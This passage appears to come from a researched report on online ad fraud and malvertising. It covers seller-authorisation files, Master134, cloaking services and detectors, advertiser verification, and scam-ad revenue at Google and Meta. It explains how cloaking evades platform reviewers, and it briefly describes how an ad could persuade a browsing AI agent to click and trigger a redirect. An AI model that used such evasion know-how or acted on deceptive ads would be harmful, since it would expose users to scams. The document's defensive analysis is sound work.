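Methbot and 3ve showed why the industry needed the second category. Methbot's false address records would have got past a simple list of data centres, and 3ve's computers really were in people's homes. The council revised the rules in 2020. They still exclude views not made by a person, even if nobody intended fraud, so a harmless search crawler's views are invalid too.

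### How a buyer checks a seller

Methbot could sell counterfeit pages because buyers had no easy way to find out who was allowed to sell a site's ad space. The IAB Tech Lab responded with two formats for public seller lists. Publishers post ads.txt, introduced in 2017, and exchanges and other ad companies post sellers.json, introduced in 2019.

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's demand-side platform receives a bid request for a banner on travelsite.example. The request comes through exchange.example and gives the seller's account number as 1234. The platform, which has already downloaded the travel site's ads.txt file, looks for a line like this:

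`exchange.example, 1234, DIRECT`

The line authorises account 1234 on that exchange, and "DIRECT" means the publisher controls the account. If another company resold the space, the last word would be "RESELLER". The platform then looks up account 1234 in the exchange's sellers.json file and should find the travel site's owner, listed as a publisher. If the file names an unrelated company, something is wrong. A fraudster who offered fake views of travelsite.example through account 9876 would fail the first check, because the travel site's file doesn't list that account.

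Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019) tracked the standard for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*. Among the 100,000 most popular websites, more than 60% of the publishers that sold space in real-time auctions had adopted it. Exchanges and advertisers mostly appeared to respect the files. But the study found major exchanges buying unauthorised space, and many files contained errors that the researchers had to correct before using the data.

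A dishonest publisher can also exploit the system without breaking into anything. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) found misinformation sites that shared seller accounts with unrelated publishers. The sites' ads.txt files authorised the shared accounts, so a buyer who checked only those files would find nothing wrong. Comparing them with sellers.json could expose the mismatch, but a seller can ask to keep its name confidential there. Some reputable brands ended up advertising on sites they would probably have avoided.

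Both files protect the advertiser's money, but they don't identify who is paying for an ad, so a criminal who buys genuine space from an authorised seller passes every check.

### Master134

Check Point Research's *A Malvertising Campaign of Secrets and Lies* (2018) describes a scheme that began with a criminal on the selling side, who broke into more than 10,000 websites through a flaw in an old version of WordPress, the publishing software they ran on. A script on these sites redirected visitors to a server in Ukraine. Check Point named the attacker Master134, after the first digits of the server's network address.

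Master134 posed as an ordinary publisher and sold the visitors to Adsterra, an ad network based in Cyprus. Adsterra resold them to other ad companies, including ExoClick, EvoLeads and AdventureFeeds, whose customers sent them on to exploit kits, fake Flash updates and tech support scams. Those customers paid Master134 through the ad companies. An ads.txt check would probably not have helped, because Master134 was selling hijacked visits through its own account and did not need to claim they came from somebody else's site.

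Check Point found it suspicious that the visitors always ended up with criminals, when legitimate advertisers should have won some of the auctions. It speculated that the criminals paid Master134 directly, and that Master134 then paid the ad networks to disguise the route. But the investigation had started from traffic to an exploit kit, so the researchers may have seen mainly the visits that led to criminals. Two days after publishing the report, they removed one reseller from it because they had decided that the company was not involved.

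SearchSecurity connected eight ad companies to the scheme. All denied wrongdoing, and many said they had not known about it and had suspended the accounts once told. None would name the customers. An anonymous security executive thought the companies probably did not know and had chosen not to find out, because a business that depends on volume has good reasons not to look closely.

Adsterra's later conduct gives that view some support. The company had announced "zero tolerance" for illegal traffic, but SearchSecurity's *Adsterra still connected to malvertising campaign, despite denials* reports that Master134's server was still connecting to an Adsterra domain in the summer of 2019. After the reporters asked about it, the server stopped connecting to that domain and began connecting to a second Adsterra domain. Adsterra replied that Master134 had opened a new account, now banned, and admitted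 that it could have blocked the server's well-known address earlier. It could not say whether it had ever paid the attacker. Hagai Shechter of Fraudlogix, which sells fraud detection, pointed out that Google could survive blocking 10% of its traffic, while a small network might go out of business.

SearchSecurity also found that Master134 had used a domain belonging to another network, PropellerAds, before the switch to Adsterra in June 2017. In September 2025, the security company Infoblox called the group behind PropellerAds a threat actor and accused it of running malicious campaigns as well as carrying them for others, according to The Hacker News (2025). PropellerAds called Infoblox's report defamatory and full of false allegations, and described itself as a platform that automates dealings between independent advertisers and publishers.

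### Ads that triggered themselves

In a case from September 2026, the evidence pointed to the ad networks' own code. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied splash ads, which fill a phone's screen when an app opens. Many Chinese apps show splash ads that open the advertiser's page or app if the user shakes the phone. The app's developer decides where the ad appears, but the ad network's code library reads the motion sensor, determines what counts as a shake and reports shakes as engagement that the advertiser pays for.

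Some libraries set the threshold so low that walking triggered the ad. In one popular Wi-Fi app, ads opened by themselves while the phone lay still on a table. Wu and colleagues call these "semi-drive-by" ads because they open without any deliberate action by the user.

The ads rarely appeared on simulated phones, so the researchers built a system called AdHive that copied the hardware details of a real one. They added invented contacts, popular apps and movements too gentle to count as a deliberate shake under a Chinese technical standard. In a test on 100 apps already known to have the problem, AdHive exposed 18 without these additions and 96 with them.

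The researchers then opened each of 31,823 apps every five minutes for 24 hours. Depending on the app store, between 1.70% and 4.96% showed ads that triggered themselves. Three experts reverse-engineered 100 of the flagged apps and traced the behaviour to an ad network's library in every case. Two leading networks acknowledged the problem, and one repaid a major advertiser 4 million yuan (about $600,000), or 18% of what the advertiser had paid it over the period.

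The refund and the code analysis are strong evidence that the networks were responsible, though not necessarily that they all intended fraud. An honest network might also hide ads from simulated phones, because fraudsters use them to create fake audiences, so that behavior is suspicious but not proof of fraud. The study covered only Android apps in four Chinese stores, and the researchers did not ask users whether they had wanted to open the ads. Still, the company that measured the engagement also profited from it, and advertisers usually had no sensor data they could use to challenge the bill.

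### What a click was supposed to prove

Seller files and ad sandboxes work the same way whether a person or an AI agent is viewing the page. But the sandbox can let an ad redirect the page after a click, because browser makers treated a click as evidence that the user wanted to go somewhere. eGobbler and ScamClub had to find flaws to fake that evidence. Software that controls a browser can send clicks that the browser accepts as a user's, so an ad that persuades an agent to press a button can redirect the page without exploiting a flaw.

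Chrome's notice about a blocked redirect was also meant for a person, who could decide what to do, although the block worked even if nobody read the notice. The rules' definition of invalid traffic depended on a human viewer. Under the 2015 version, an agent that opened the travel article from a data centre would probably not have counted as an audience, even if it went on to book the room.

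## 2016 to 2026: showing reviewers one page and victims another

eGobbler and ScamClub needed browser flaws, which Google and Apple eventually fixed. Cloaking needs no flaw, because any web server can send different pages to different visitors. The adsloader.com campaign of 2011 already hid its fake scanner from visitors on Amazon's cloud service. Over the following years, criminals who could not build such a filter themselves began to buy or rent one.

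### How a server sorts its visitors

Suppose a criminal runs an ad for a fake Lisbon booking site. When somebody clicks it, their browser sends the criminal's server a request that reveals their network address, which shows roughly where they are and which company provides their connection. The request also includes a description of the browser and often the address of the page the visitor came from. A script can then collect more details about the device and record whether the visitor behaves like a person. The server uses these clues to guess whether the visitor is a reviewer or a potential victim, and sends either a harmless page or the scam.

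A reviewer who sees the scam may close the criminal's ad account, whereas showing a potential victim the harmless page wastes only one click. It therefore makes sense for the criminal to show the harmless page to anyone who might be a reviewer.

Honest sites use the same clues to fit a page to a phone or show prices in local currency, so a difference between two visitors' pages does not prove cloaking. The difference can also arise before visitors reach the landing page. *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online* (Richardson, 2024) describes scammers who redirected people to fake virus warnings by abusing tracking templates, which are settings that advertisers use to measure clicks.

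### Ten cloaking packages and a detector

For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, obtained the ten cloaking packages discussed most on underground forums. Prices ranged from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated packages all checked the visitor's network address, browser description and previous page. Four could select visitors by country, and two showed the page meant for victims to an address only once in 24 hours.

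Some packages came with lists of IP addresses to block. One list, which cost $350 a year and changed twice a day, contained 54,166 addresses, mostly of search engine crawlers. Customers could send the seller details of their own visitors, which helped the seller spot new crawlers. Another list covered about 51.7 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations and individuals, including security companies, cloud providers and universities.

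The researchers then built a detector that opened each page with 11 combinations of browser and network, ranging from a simple program that identified itself as Google's crawler to Chrome on a home or mobile connection. The detector compared the text, structure, images, screenshots and redirects that each combination received. Because many pages, such as news sites, change slightly between visits, it made each visit three times to measure the normal variation. A cloaked page would differ much more between the fake crawler and a home browser than between two visits from the same browser.

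Invernizzi and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 75,079 popular websites, which they assumed were honest, and 19,867 counterfeit luxury shops from an earlier study of cloaking. It classified 95.5% of them correctly, but that figure is high largely because honest sites made up four-fifths of the total. The detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest sites and missed 18% of the shops. Some of those shops had closed or did not cloak, so the true miss rate was probably lower.

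Next, the team ran the detector on 20,506 Google ads for weight-loss products and popular mobile software, and estimated that 4.9% led to pages that cloaked against Google's crawler. Criminals favoured these topics, so the figure is a poor guide to ads in general. Even for these ads, it is uncertain. If false alarms were as common as in the test, about 175 of the roughly 1,000 flagged ads did not lead to cloaking pages, although the detector would also have missed some that did.

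The detector could find a difference only if at least one of its 11 visitors reached the scam. If an attacker targeted only customers of a single foreign phone company, all 11 might receive the same harmless page. Invernizzi and colleagues expected attackers to narrow their targets like this, even though they would lose some real customers. They also found that the smallest set-up that still worked acceptably was a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Google's crawler, all using addresses that belonged to Google or its cloud service. They advised testing this minimum regularly, in case cloaking improved.

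Later studies of phishing sites, which steal passwords and other personal details, suggest that it did. People reach these sites through emails as well as ads, but the filters work the same way. *CrawlPhish*, a study of 112,005 phishing sites, found that the share with cloaking scripts that run in the visitor's browser rose from 23% to 34% over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to build such sites, and found server-side filters in 97% of them. Criminals copy much of this code from each other. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found address blocklists in 600 kits and an identical set of filter files in 126 kits.

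### 1Campaign and the limits of re-checking

Varonis' *1Campaign* (2026) describes a cloaking service for criminals who advertise on Google. Its developer had maintained it for more than three years and offered support on Telegram. Customers could choose which countries and devices to target, and a separate tool helped them launch both harmless and malicious search ads. A dashboard listed each visitor's location, internet provider and fraud score from 0 to 100. Visitors from several security and cloud companies scored 100. Some visitors from Microsoft's network scored 0, but the service blocked them anyway, so it evidently did not rely on the score alone.

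In one campaign, the service had let through 10 of 1,676 visitors, or 0.6%. This doesn't measure the filter's accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the other 1,666 were reviewers, unrelated bots or people in the wrong country. If all 1,676 had arrived through paid clicks, the criminal would have bought about 168 clicks for each visitor who saw the scam, so most were probably bots that had found the address some other way.

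A platform that re-checks landing pages from data-centre or cloud addresses is unlikely to find the scam however often it visits, because such a filter blocks those addresses as a group. If every visit had an independent 0.6% chance of reaching the scam, 100 visits would give the platform a 45% chance of seeing it at least once, and 500 visits would give it a 95% chance. But when the addresses are blocked, repeated visits add almost nothing, and the platform can record 500 clean results for a page that is robbing its users.

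Varonis says that cloaked ads run until victims report them or somebody flags the campaign manually. The company sells a scanner that imitates real users, so it benefits if people believe ordinary scanners fail, but another security company's investigation is consistent with its claim. Huntress' *From W-2 to BYOVD* traces a campaign, active since at least January 2026, in which attackers bought Google ads aimed at people searching for American tax forms. The ads led to a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer, and Huntress found more than 60 of these remote connections among its customers.

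The tax-form page used two commercial cloaking services. The server first sent details of the visit to JustCloakIt, and a script from Adspect then checked the visitor's browser and hardware for signs of automation. Adspect costs $299 to $999 a month and advertises that it does not care what its customers run. It says it blocks more than 2 billion addresses, about 40 times as many as the largest list that Invernizzi and colleagues found. That is nearly half of all possible addresses in the older, still common numbering system, so if the claim is true, Adspect probably blocks many ordinary people too. It also blocks Google Safe Browsing and Confiant, two services meant to catch malicious ads.

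Cloaking also makes a platform's own statistics hard to interpret. *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (Courington, 2026) says Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads in 2025 before anyone saw them. But Google can count only the violations it knows about, so an undiscovered cloaked ad would not lower the percentage.

### Better disguises for reviewers

The obvious remedy is to visit from home and mobile connections, which a criminal can't block without losing victims. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, tested how much this helps. Over three weeks, they visited 32,487 suspicious addresses in three ways. One browser always used an American cloud service. Another picked a random combination of device, country and network each time, to resemble a typical user. For the third, a language model looked at successful and failed visits to similar sites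 and suggested the kind of visitor the attacker probably wanted. The table shows the results with the best of the three phishing detectors they used.

| How the browser visited | Phishing sites it caught | Harmless sites it cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an American cloud service | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| As a random typical user | 68.0% | 58.1% |
| As the attacker's likely target | 95.0% | 89.6% |

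Looking like a random user helped only a little, because a third of the possible combinations still used a data centre and many of the others were in the wrong country. A reviewer using a home connection in Brazil, for example, would be no use against a scam aimed at Japan. More than half of the model's suggestions were for home connections in Japan.

Cloaking may not explain all of the impressive gain from matching the target. Getting past a filter should help a detector catch phishing sites, but there is no obvious reason it should also make the detector flag fewer harmless ones. Nakano and colleagues also relied on about 90 antivirus engines to decide which sites were phishing, and cloaking can fool those engines too.

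Attackers can respond by narrowing their targets further or checking the device more closely. Adspect's script, for example, may recognise a simulated computer even on a home connection. A reviewer's home IP address also becomes useless once it is on a shared blocklist.

Repeat visits can catch an advertiser who shows everybody a harmless page during review and replaces it afterwards, but they do little against a server that identifies the reviewer. Returning from the same address can make things worse, since some of the packages from 2016 treated anybody who came back within a day as a crawler. Reviewers therefore need to use a fresh address for each visit and follow the steps a customer would take. In the 2016 study, 18% of the cloaked ads revealed the scam only after the visitor clicked on something.

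### Checking from the user's browser

Attackers cannot hide the scam from the people they want to deceive, so a check in the victim's browser can examine the scam page itself. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) presented a system that did this with a browser extension. When a user opened a page, the extension fetched a summary of the page served to a crawler at the same address and compared it with the page the user received.

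The summaries had to be small and tolerate ordinary changes to a page. The system reduced a page's words to one 64-bit fingerprint and its layout to another, using a method that gives similar pages similar fingerprints. The server crawled each page several times to learn how much the fingerprints normally varied, and the extension raised an alarm when the fingerprints of the user's page fell outside that range. In the researchers' test, the system detected 97.1% of cloaked pages, with false alarms on 0.3% of the others.

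Advertisers pay for each click, in some cases more than $100, so a reviewer who clicks on live ads to test them spends honest advertisers' money, which Duan and colleagues regard as click fraud. Their extension avoided this by checking only ads that a user had already clicked. The contents of the user's page stayed on the user's computer, but the prototype sent the server the address of every page it checked. The researchers suggested a way to hide the addresses but did not build it.

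Invernizzi and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2016. An ad network could attach a summary of the reviewed page to each ad's link, so that the browser could warn the user if a very different page loaded. Or browsers could anonymously send the network summaries of the pages they received, and the network would check again if a summary did not match its own.

An attacker can respond by keeping the two pages nearly identical. About 61% of the cloaked ads in the 2016 study already altered part of a page instead of sending the visitor elsewhere. A harmless page and a scam might differ by only one button, though the scam is likely to be less persuasive the less an attacker can change. Attackers can also send false reports to get an innocent site blocked. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested relying on the majority of reports, which works less well for pages with few visitors.

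Some browsers look for signs of a scam without comparing pages. In 2025, Microsoft added a blocker to Edge for false virus warnings that fill the screen, according to text/plain's *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024, later updated), a blog post by an engineer on Microsoft's security software. The engineer points out that attackers can also download the browser and adjust a page until the detector no longer reacts, and that most people won't notice the difference.

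### Penalties and new accounts

A rule against cloaking lets a platform punish an advertiser without identifying the scam, as long as the platform can show that the advertiser deliberately sent reviewers a different page. Richardson notes that Google has such a rule for landing pages. But the penalty usually falls on an account, and an attacker who expects to lose accounts can prepare several.

Apple has the same difficulty with apps. Saleh (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, found 19 apps in 12 days that passed Apple's review as harmless tools and were then switched remotely into imitations of Meta's Ads Manager. Two of them bought ads that placed them above Meta's real app in search results. In October 2026, Apple had made its rule against hidden features more prominent. Developers who break the rule risk losing their accounts, but each fake app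 came from a different account, so the threat was probably not much of a deterrent, as Heer (2026) observes in a comment on Saleh's findings. Penalties would hurt more if new accounts were hard to get, and making them hard to get is one purpose of advertiser verification.

### Making people look like reviewers

Zhang and colleagues disguised users as reviewers. Their browser extension, Spartacus, changed the details a browser sends with each request so that the user looked like a security crawler. From November 2020 to July 2021, browsers with the extension visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses, and 82.3% of those addresses did not show the phishing page. Of 10,000 harmless sites on services that filter suspicious traffic, 99.84% still opened with the extension.

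If many people used such an extension, criminals would have to relax their filters to reach them, and real crawlers could then get in too. The criminals' best response would probably be to filter more by network address. Spartacus made changing the address optional because of privacy concerns.

The trick worked because criminals assumed that reviewers were machines and victims were people. Platforms make the same assumption when they send automated crawlers and wait for human complaints. An AI agent browsing from a data centre looks like a reviewer, so criminals' current filters would often send it the harmless page. The same agent in its user's browser at home might look enough like a person to receive the scam. The data centre protects the agent only by accident, and that protection depends on criminals having no interest in agents. But an agent with a stored payment card is worth deceiving,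 and a server that can recognise agents can show them a page that neither people nor reviewers see.

Complaints may also become rarer if agents do the buying. Courington asks holiday shoppers to check the web address before buying and to report suspicious ads through a menu beside them. An agent that books the fake hotel room may do neither, and its user may never have seen the ad.

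## 2020 to 2026: scam ads, advertiser verification and platform revenue

A cloaking service such as 1Campaign, which Varonis described, can hide a scam from reviewers, but the scammer still needs an account to buy the ads. From 2020, platforms and a few governments used identity checks on advertisers to try to make those accounts harder to get. As exploit kits declined, many criminals switched to ads that tricked people into giving up money or passwords.

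Scammers also used search engines and social networks more. More than 44% of Google searches are for a brand, according to *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads* (Dekker, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A search ad can therefore reach people just as they are looking for their bank or a company's help desk.

### Scams without malware

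*ScamWorld* (2026) gives an example from Australia. The top sponsored result on Google offered a television on wheels for about A$124. After about a second, the ad's landing page redirected the browser to another domain, where a fake shop used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop displayed fake trust seals, and counters suggested that stock was running out. ALDI did not sell such a television, a fact included in Google's own AI summary.

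An antivirus scanner would find nothing wrong with this shop, because it is an ordinary web page that takes payments. Tech support scams also need little or no malicious code. Malwarebytes' *Dozens of Google products targeted by scammers via malicious search ads* describes a false alert that shows the phone number of a call centre, which persuades callers to buy gift cards or log into their bank account. The alert page was on Microsoft's cloud service, and its address changed regularly, so blocking one address achieved little.

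Browser blocklists miss most of these sites. *ReDence* (2026) presents a system for finding scam websites and tested the sites it found against Chrome with Google's enhanced protection turned on. Google Safe Browsing flagged 16.3% of them, and domain registrars had taken down only 17.7%. Google's true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because any honest site that the system wrongly labelled a scam would count as a miss.

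### 53,000 search ads for 605 brands

Over 24 days in October and November 2024, Dekker's program searched Google for 605 brand names, alone and with words such as "login" and "support". For each sponsored result, it recorded the advertiser's name, followed the ad to its landing page, and saved screenshots and a log of the redirects. It collected 52,946 ads. Dekker then looked through some of them by hand and wrote six rules to find similar cases in the rest.

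| What the rule looked for | Ads flagged | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A commission link to the brand the user had searched for | 3,781 | About 3% |
| A discount site aimed at people searching for the brand | 153 | About 8% |
| A landing domain that at least five security companies called malicious | 84 | None |
| A landing domain different from the one shown in the ad | 77 | 6.5% |
| A domain name with an ending such as ".com" hidden inside it | 47 | 4.3% |
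| A phone number in the landing page's address, when the ad offered support | 18 | 5.6% |

The rules flagged 7.9% of the ads, but most of those cost the brand money and did not directly harm the user. In the largest group, advertisers advertised on a brand's name and sent people to its real website through a commission link, so the brand paid for customers who were already going there. Only 167 ads, about 0.3%, led to phishing pages or fake support lines.

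Dekker deliberately included brands that scammers were known to target, so the 0.3% is not an estimate for Google as a whole. It may also be too low for the brands in the study, because the program searched through a commercial VPN, and cloaking filters may well recognise the VPN's addresses. One ad for DMarket, a marketplace for video game items, sometimes led the program to the real site and sometimes to a copy that stole passwords.

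The risk was much higher for some searches than for others. Searches for the antivirus company McAfee returned 774 ads, 79 of them for malicious domains. Searches for Facebook returned 39 ads, 4 of them for an unusual kind of fake support line that appeared only when the search included the word "support".

These ads linked to the search page on Facebook's real website, with the scammer's phone number already entered as the search text, so the number appeared under Facebook's logo. The ads complied with Google's requirement that the domain in an ad match the domain of its landing page. Dekker tested the websites of 50 of the largest American companies and found that 43 would display a phone number in the same way.

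Scammers can also host a page on a trusted company's service. *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console* (Rijo, 2026) describes a fake login page on Google Sites, which lets anyone publish a page under a Google address. The page sent the engineer's login details to a domain registered in August 2026, but checking the landing page's domain would have shown only Google's name.

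### Verified accounts for rent

Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before or while it runs ads. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify every advertiser and said in 2025 that it had passed 90%, according to Reuters articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Users can open a box beside an ad to see the advertiser's name and country.

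Most of the advertisers that Dekker flagged had passed Google's verification. The four rules that mainly caught phishing and fake support lines flagged 33 advertisers, counting an advertiser once for each rule it broke, and Google had verified 31 of them. But nearly all the other advertisers were verified too. Only 1.5% of American advertisers in the sample were not. Dekker also could not count the criminals who gave up when Google asked for documents. The result therefore shows that a verified name is weak evidence that an ad is honest, but it does not prove that verification is useless.

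Some criminals apparently rent advertising accounts so that their ads run under another company's name. One Hong Kong company had 479 ads in the sample, and the rules flagged 471 of them, mostly for commission links. The company had run about 20,000 campaigns on unrelated subjects, but Dekker could find no website for it. Vietnamese-language Facebook groups with thousands of members were offering access to its account, usually for cryptocurrency. The company may not have known about this, since the sellers could have hijacked the account.

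Others steal advertisers' accounts. Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* (2025) describes criminals who bought Google ads that imitated Google's advertising service and led to fake login pages. The criminals stole the accounts of advertisers who logged in, and Malwarebytes believes they mostly meant to resell those accounts. Dekker found a verified travel agency whose account had run ads for fake Facebook support and a phishing ad for DMarket. The agency may have been a victim itself, but people who thought it had cheated them left it angry reviews.

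A platform that checks documents once and never checks who is using the account can make the same mistake the New York Times made with the fake Vonage ads.

### What Google's 99% measures

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. About 602 million of the ads and 4 million of the accounts were associated with scams. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, a blog post about the same figures, repeats the claim that Google caught over 99% of violating ads before people saw them.

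If the 8.3 billion ads were exactly 99% of all the ads that broke the rules, the total would be about 8.384 billion (8.3 billion divided by 0.99), and the missing 1% would be about 84 million ads.

The real number could be far from 84 million. According to the report's text, Google stopped over 99% "of the 8.3 billion ads we blocked or removed" before anyone saw them. By that definition, up to 83 million ads ran before Google removed them. That count excludes ads Google never discovered, such as cloaked ones. "Over 99%" is also vague, since a rate of 99.9% would reduce the 84 million to about 8 million.

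The figures also don't give a miss rate for scams. Scam-related ads were about 7% of the total, which also includes trademark disputes and many other violations. Applying a 1% miss rate to the 602 million scam-related ads gives about 6 million missed, but Google probably misses a larger share of them because scammers work harder to avoid detection than a shop that misuses a trademark. A count of missed ads also wouldn't show how many people saw them, since one ad might reach nobody or millions.

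Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) puts the number of ads Google blocked in 2024 at 5.1 billion, so the 2025 total of 8.3 billion was a rise of 63%. According to PPC Land, account suspensions rose from 12.7 million in 2023 to 39.2 million in 2024, then fell by more than a third in 2025. Google attributes the fall to its Gemini models, which it says judge an advertiser's intent better, and it reports 80% fewer wrongful suspensions. But the number of blocked ads per suspended account rose from about 130 in 2024 to about 330 in 2025. Google may now stop more ads before they justify a suspension, or bad advertisers may keep their accounts for longer.

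Ad review has become faster. Google's Keerat Sharma told the Associated Press (2026) that analysing an ad's material used to take seconds, minutes or longer and can now take milliseconds. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new ads in its main text format as soon as advertisers submitted them.

### AdLens and the ads that stayed up

Outsiders can check some of this because large platforms publish archives of their ads. Meta opened its Ad Library in 2018, and Google followed with what is now the Ads Transparency Center. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to provide such archives. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) describe the archives as one of the law's two main tools for ad transparency, along with explanations to users of why they saw an ad. *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use the relevant provisions, Articles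 26 and 39, to audit platforms.

In 2026, researchers at New York University and Radboud University used Google's archive to build AdLens, a two-stage system that searches for deceptive software ads. According to the Russian news report *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026), the team collected 188,834 ads for software, phone utilities and computer equipment, and had 112,761 left after removing duplicates with identical text.

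1. A small language model ranked the ads by how closely they resembled known scams. This was cheap and reduced the number that needed a closer look.
2. Two larger models classified each suspicious ad independently. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

AdLens found 238 ads that frightened people with invented threats, such as 33 types of virus on their phone. Europeans saw these ads more than 16 million times. Another 3,346 ads made false promises, such as to locate anyone from a phone number, and had about 90 million views. A further 258 concealed who was advertising or what the ad was for. One French ad that identified neither the advertiser nor the product had 1.6 million views.

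Together these were about 3.4% of the ads examined. The second group probably includes a lot of exaggerated marketing, so 3.4% is not a fraud rate. Dekker found that advertisers disappear completely from the archive when Google removes them, and that some ads were missing while they were still running. AdLens therefore mainly found deceptive ads that Google had not acted on, some of which had run for years. It covered only ads shown in the European Economic Area and worked less well on ads without text.

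The researchers reported more than 20 of the ads to Google. They used a European account because Google sends progress updates to European users but not to Americans. Google decided that most of the ads broke no rules, and some of the ads it agreed did break them were still visible a week later.

In one case, 42 ads pointed to a domain connected with TamperedChef, a campaign that spread password-stealing malware through fake PDF software. The researchers reported one ad and Google removed it, but the other 41 kept running, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. Google seems not to have searched for other ads with the same destination. Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, wants Google to block such domains, but acknowledges that attackers often change them. Blocking this one would still have stopped all 42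 ads.

Ordinary users have had similar trouble. atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026) is one iPhone owner's account of a YouTube ad that imitated a "storage full" alert. The owner reported it twice, and Google replied both times that the ad was fine. Gemini identified the ad as deceptive within seconds when the owner showed it the ad. In its own report, Google says it acted on four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, but does not say what share it rejected.

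AdLens was cheap to run. Its models classified the ads in under 12 hours on a graphics processor that cost $1.57 an hour, so that stage cost less than $19. Google's task is harder, because a false-alarm rate that hardly matters in a study of 112,761 ads could block millions of honest ones at its scale. But this difficulty does not explain why Google left up ads it had already agreed were violations.

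### What Meta earned from scam ads

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos, prohibited medical products and other banned goods. The scam ads that showed clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that users saw them 15 billion times a day.

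Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to provide it.

Meta's systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be fraudulent and automatically banned only those rated at least 95% likely. If 100 advertisers were each rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, and the ratings were accurate, about 90 would be scammers, but none would be banned automatically. If the only options were banning an advertiser and doing nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if one wrongful ban did as much harm as leaving 19 scammers in place.

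Meta did have an intermediate measure, which it called penalty bids. It charged suspected scammers more to win an ad auction, so that they would buy fewer ads. The higher price of the ads they still bought made up for some of the lost sales. According to Stone, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. A surcharge probably does least against the most profitable scams, because their operators can best afford it.

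In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, and expected regulators to impose penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document, this income would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement.

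Meta's experience in China suggests that stricter enforcement reduces banned advertising while it continues. Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from banned ads. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted some restrictions on Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

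Many of the Chinese ads came through large agencies that let smaller ones use their accounts. If Meta's systems flagged an ad from such an account, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days. To test the arrangement, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz told three resellers that the ads would break Meta's rules, and each still sold access for $30 or less. The ads, which asked people if they wanted a return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 users.

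User complaints were a weak safeguard. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about scammers sending messages, a count that did not include scam ads. Stone later said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, but people who never get an answer may also stop reporting them.

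### What happened when governments required verification

Meta estimated that it could verify all its advertisers in any country within six weeks. Doing so worldwide would have cost about $2 billion, and Meta would also have lost up to 4.8% of its revenue because some advertisers would fail or refuse the check. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

A 2023 law in Taiwan required platforms to verify financial advertisers, and when scams continued, regulators extended the rule to all advertisers. They told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Singapore also made verification compulsory.

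Neither set of results is independent. Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in the two markets by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that, over about a year, investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating somebody fell by 94%. But by then Taiwan also had its own AI system scanning ads on Meta's platform, a website where citizens could report them, and the threat of fines. The 29% is therefore probably closer to the effect of verification alone, while the ministry's figures show what a government might achieve by combining several measures.

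Some of the scams moved to other countries. If an unverified advertiser had chosen several countries and could no longer reach Taiwan, Meta's system showed its ads more often in the others. Meta recognised in an internal document from March 2025 that both the revenue and the harm would move. The reduction in scams was therefore smaller worldwide than in Taiwan, though nobody has published a worldwide figure.

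Japan considered a similar rule in 2024. Meta's staff identified the words people in Japan used to search for scams in the Ad Library, repeated those searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. According to the documents, one aim was to make the ads "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone argued that this was not misleading, because the deleted ads disappeared from Meta's platforms as well. They did, but regulators' searches no longer returned a fair sample of the ads that remained. Japan did not make verification compulsory, and Meta went on to use the same method in other countries.

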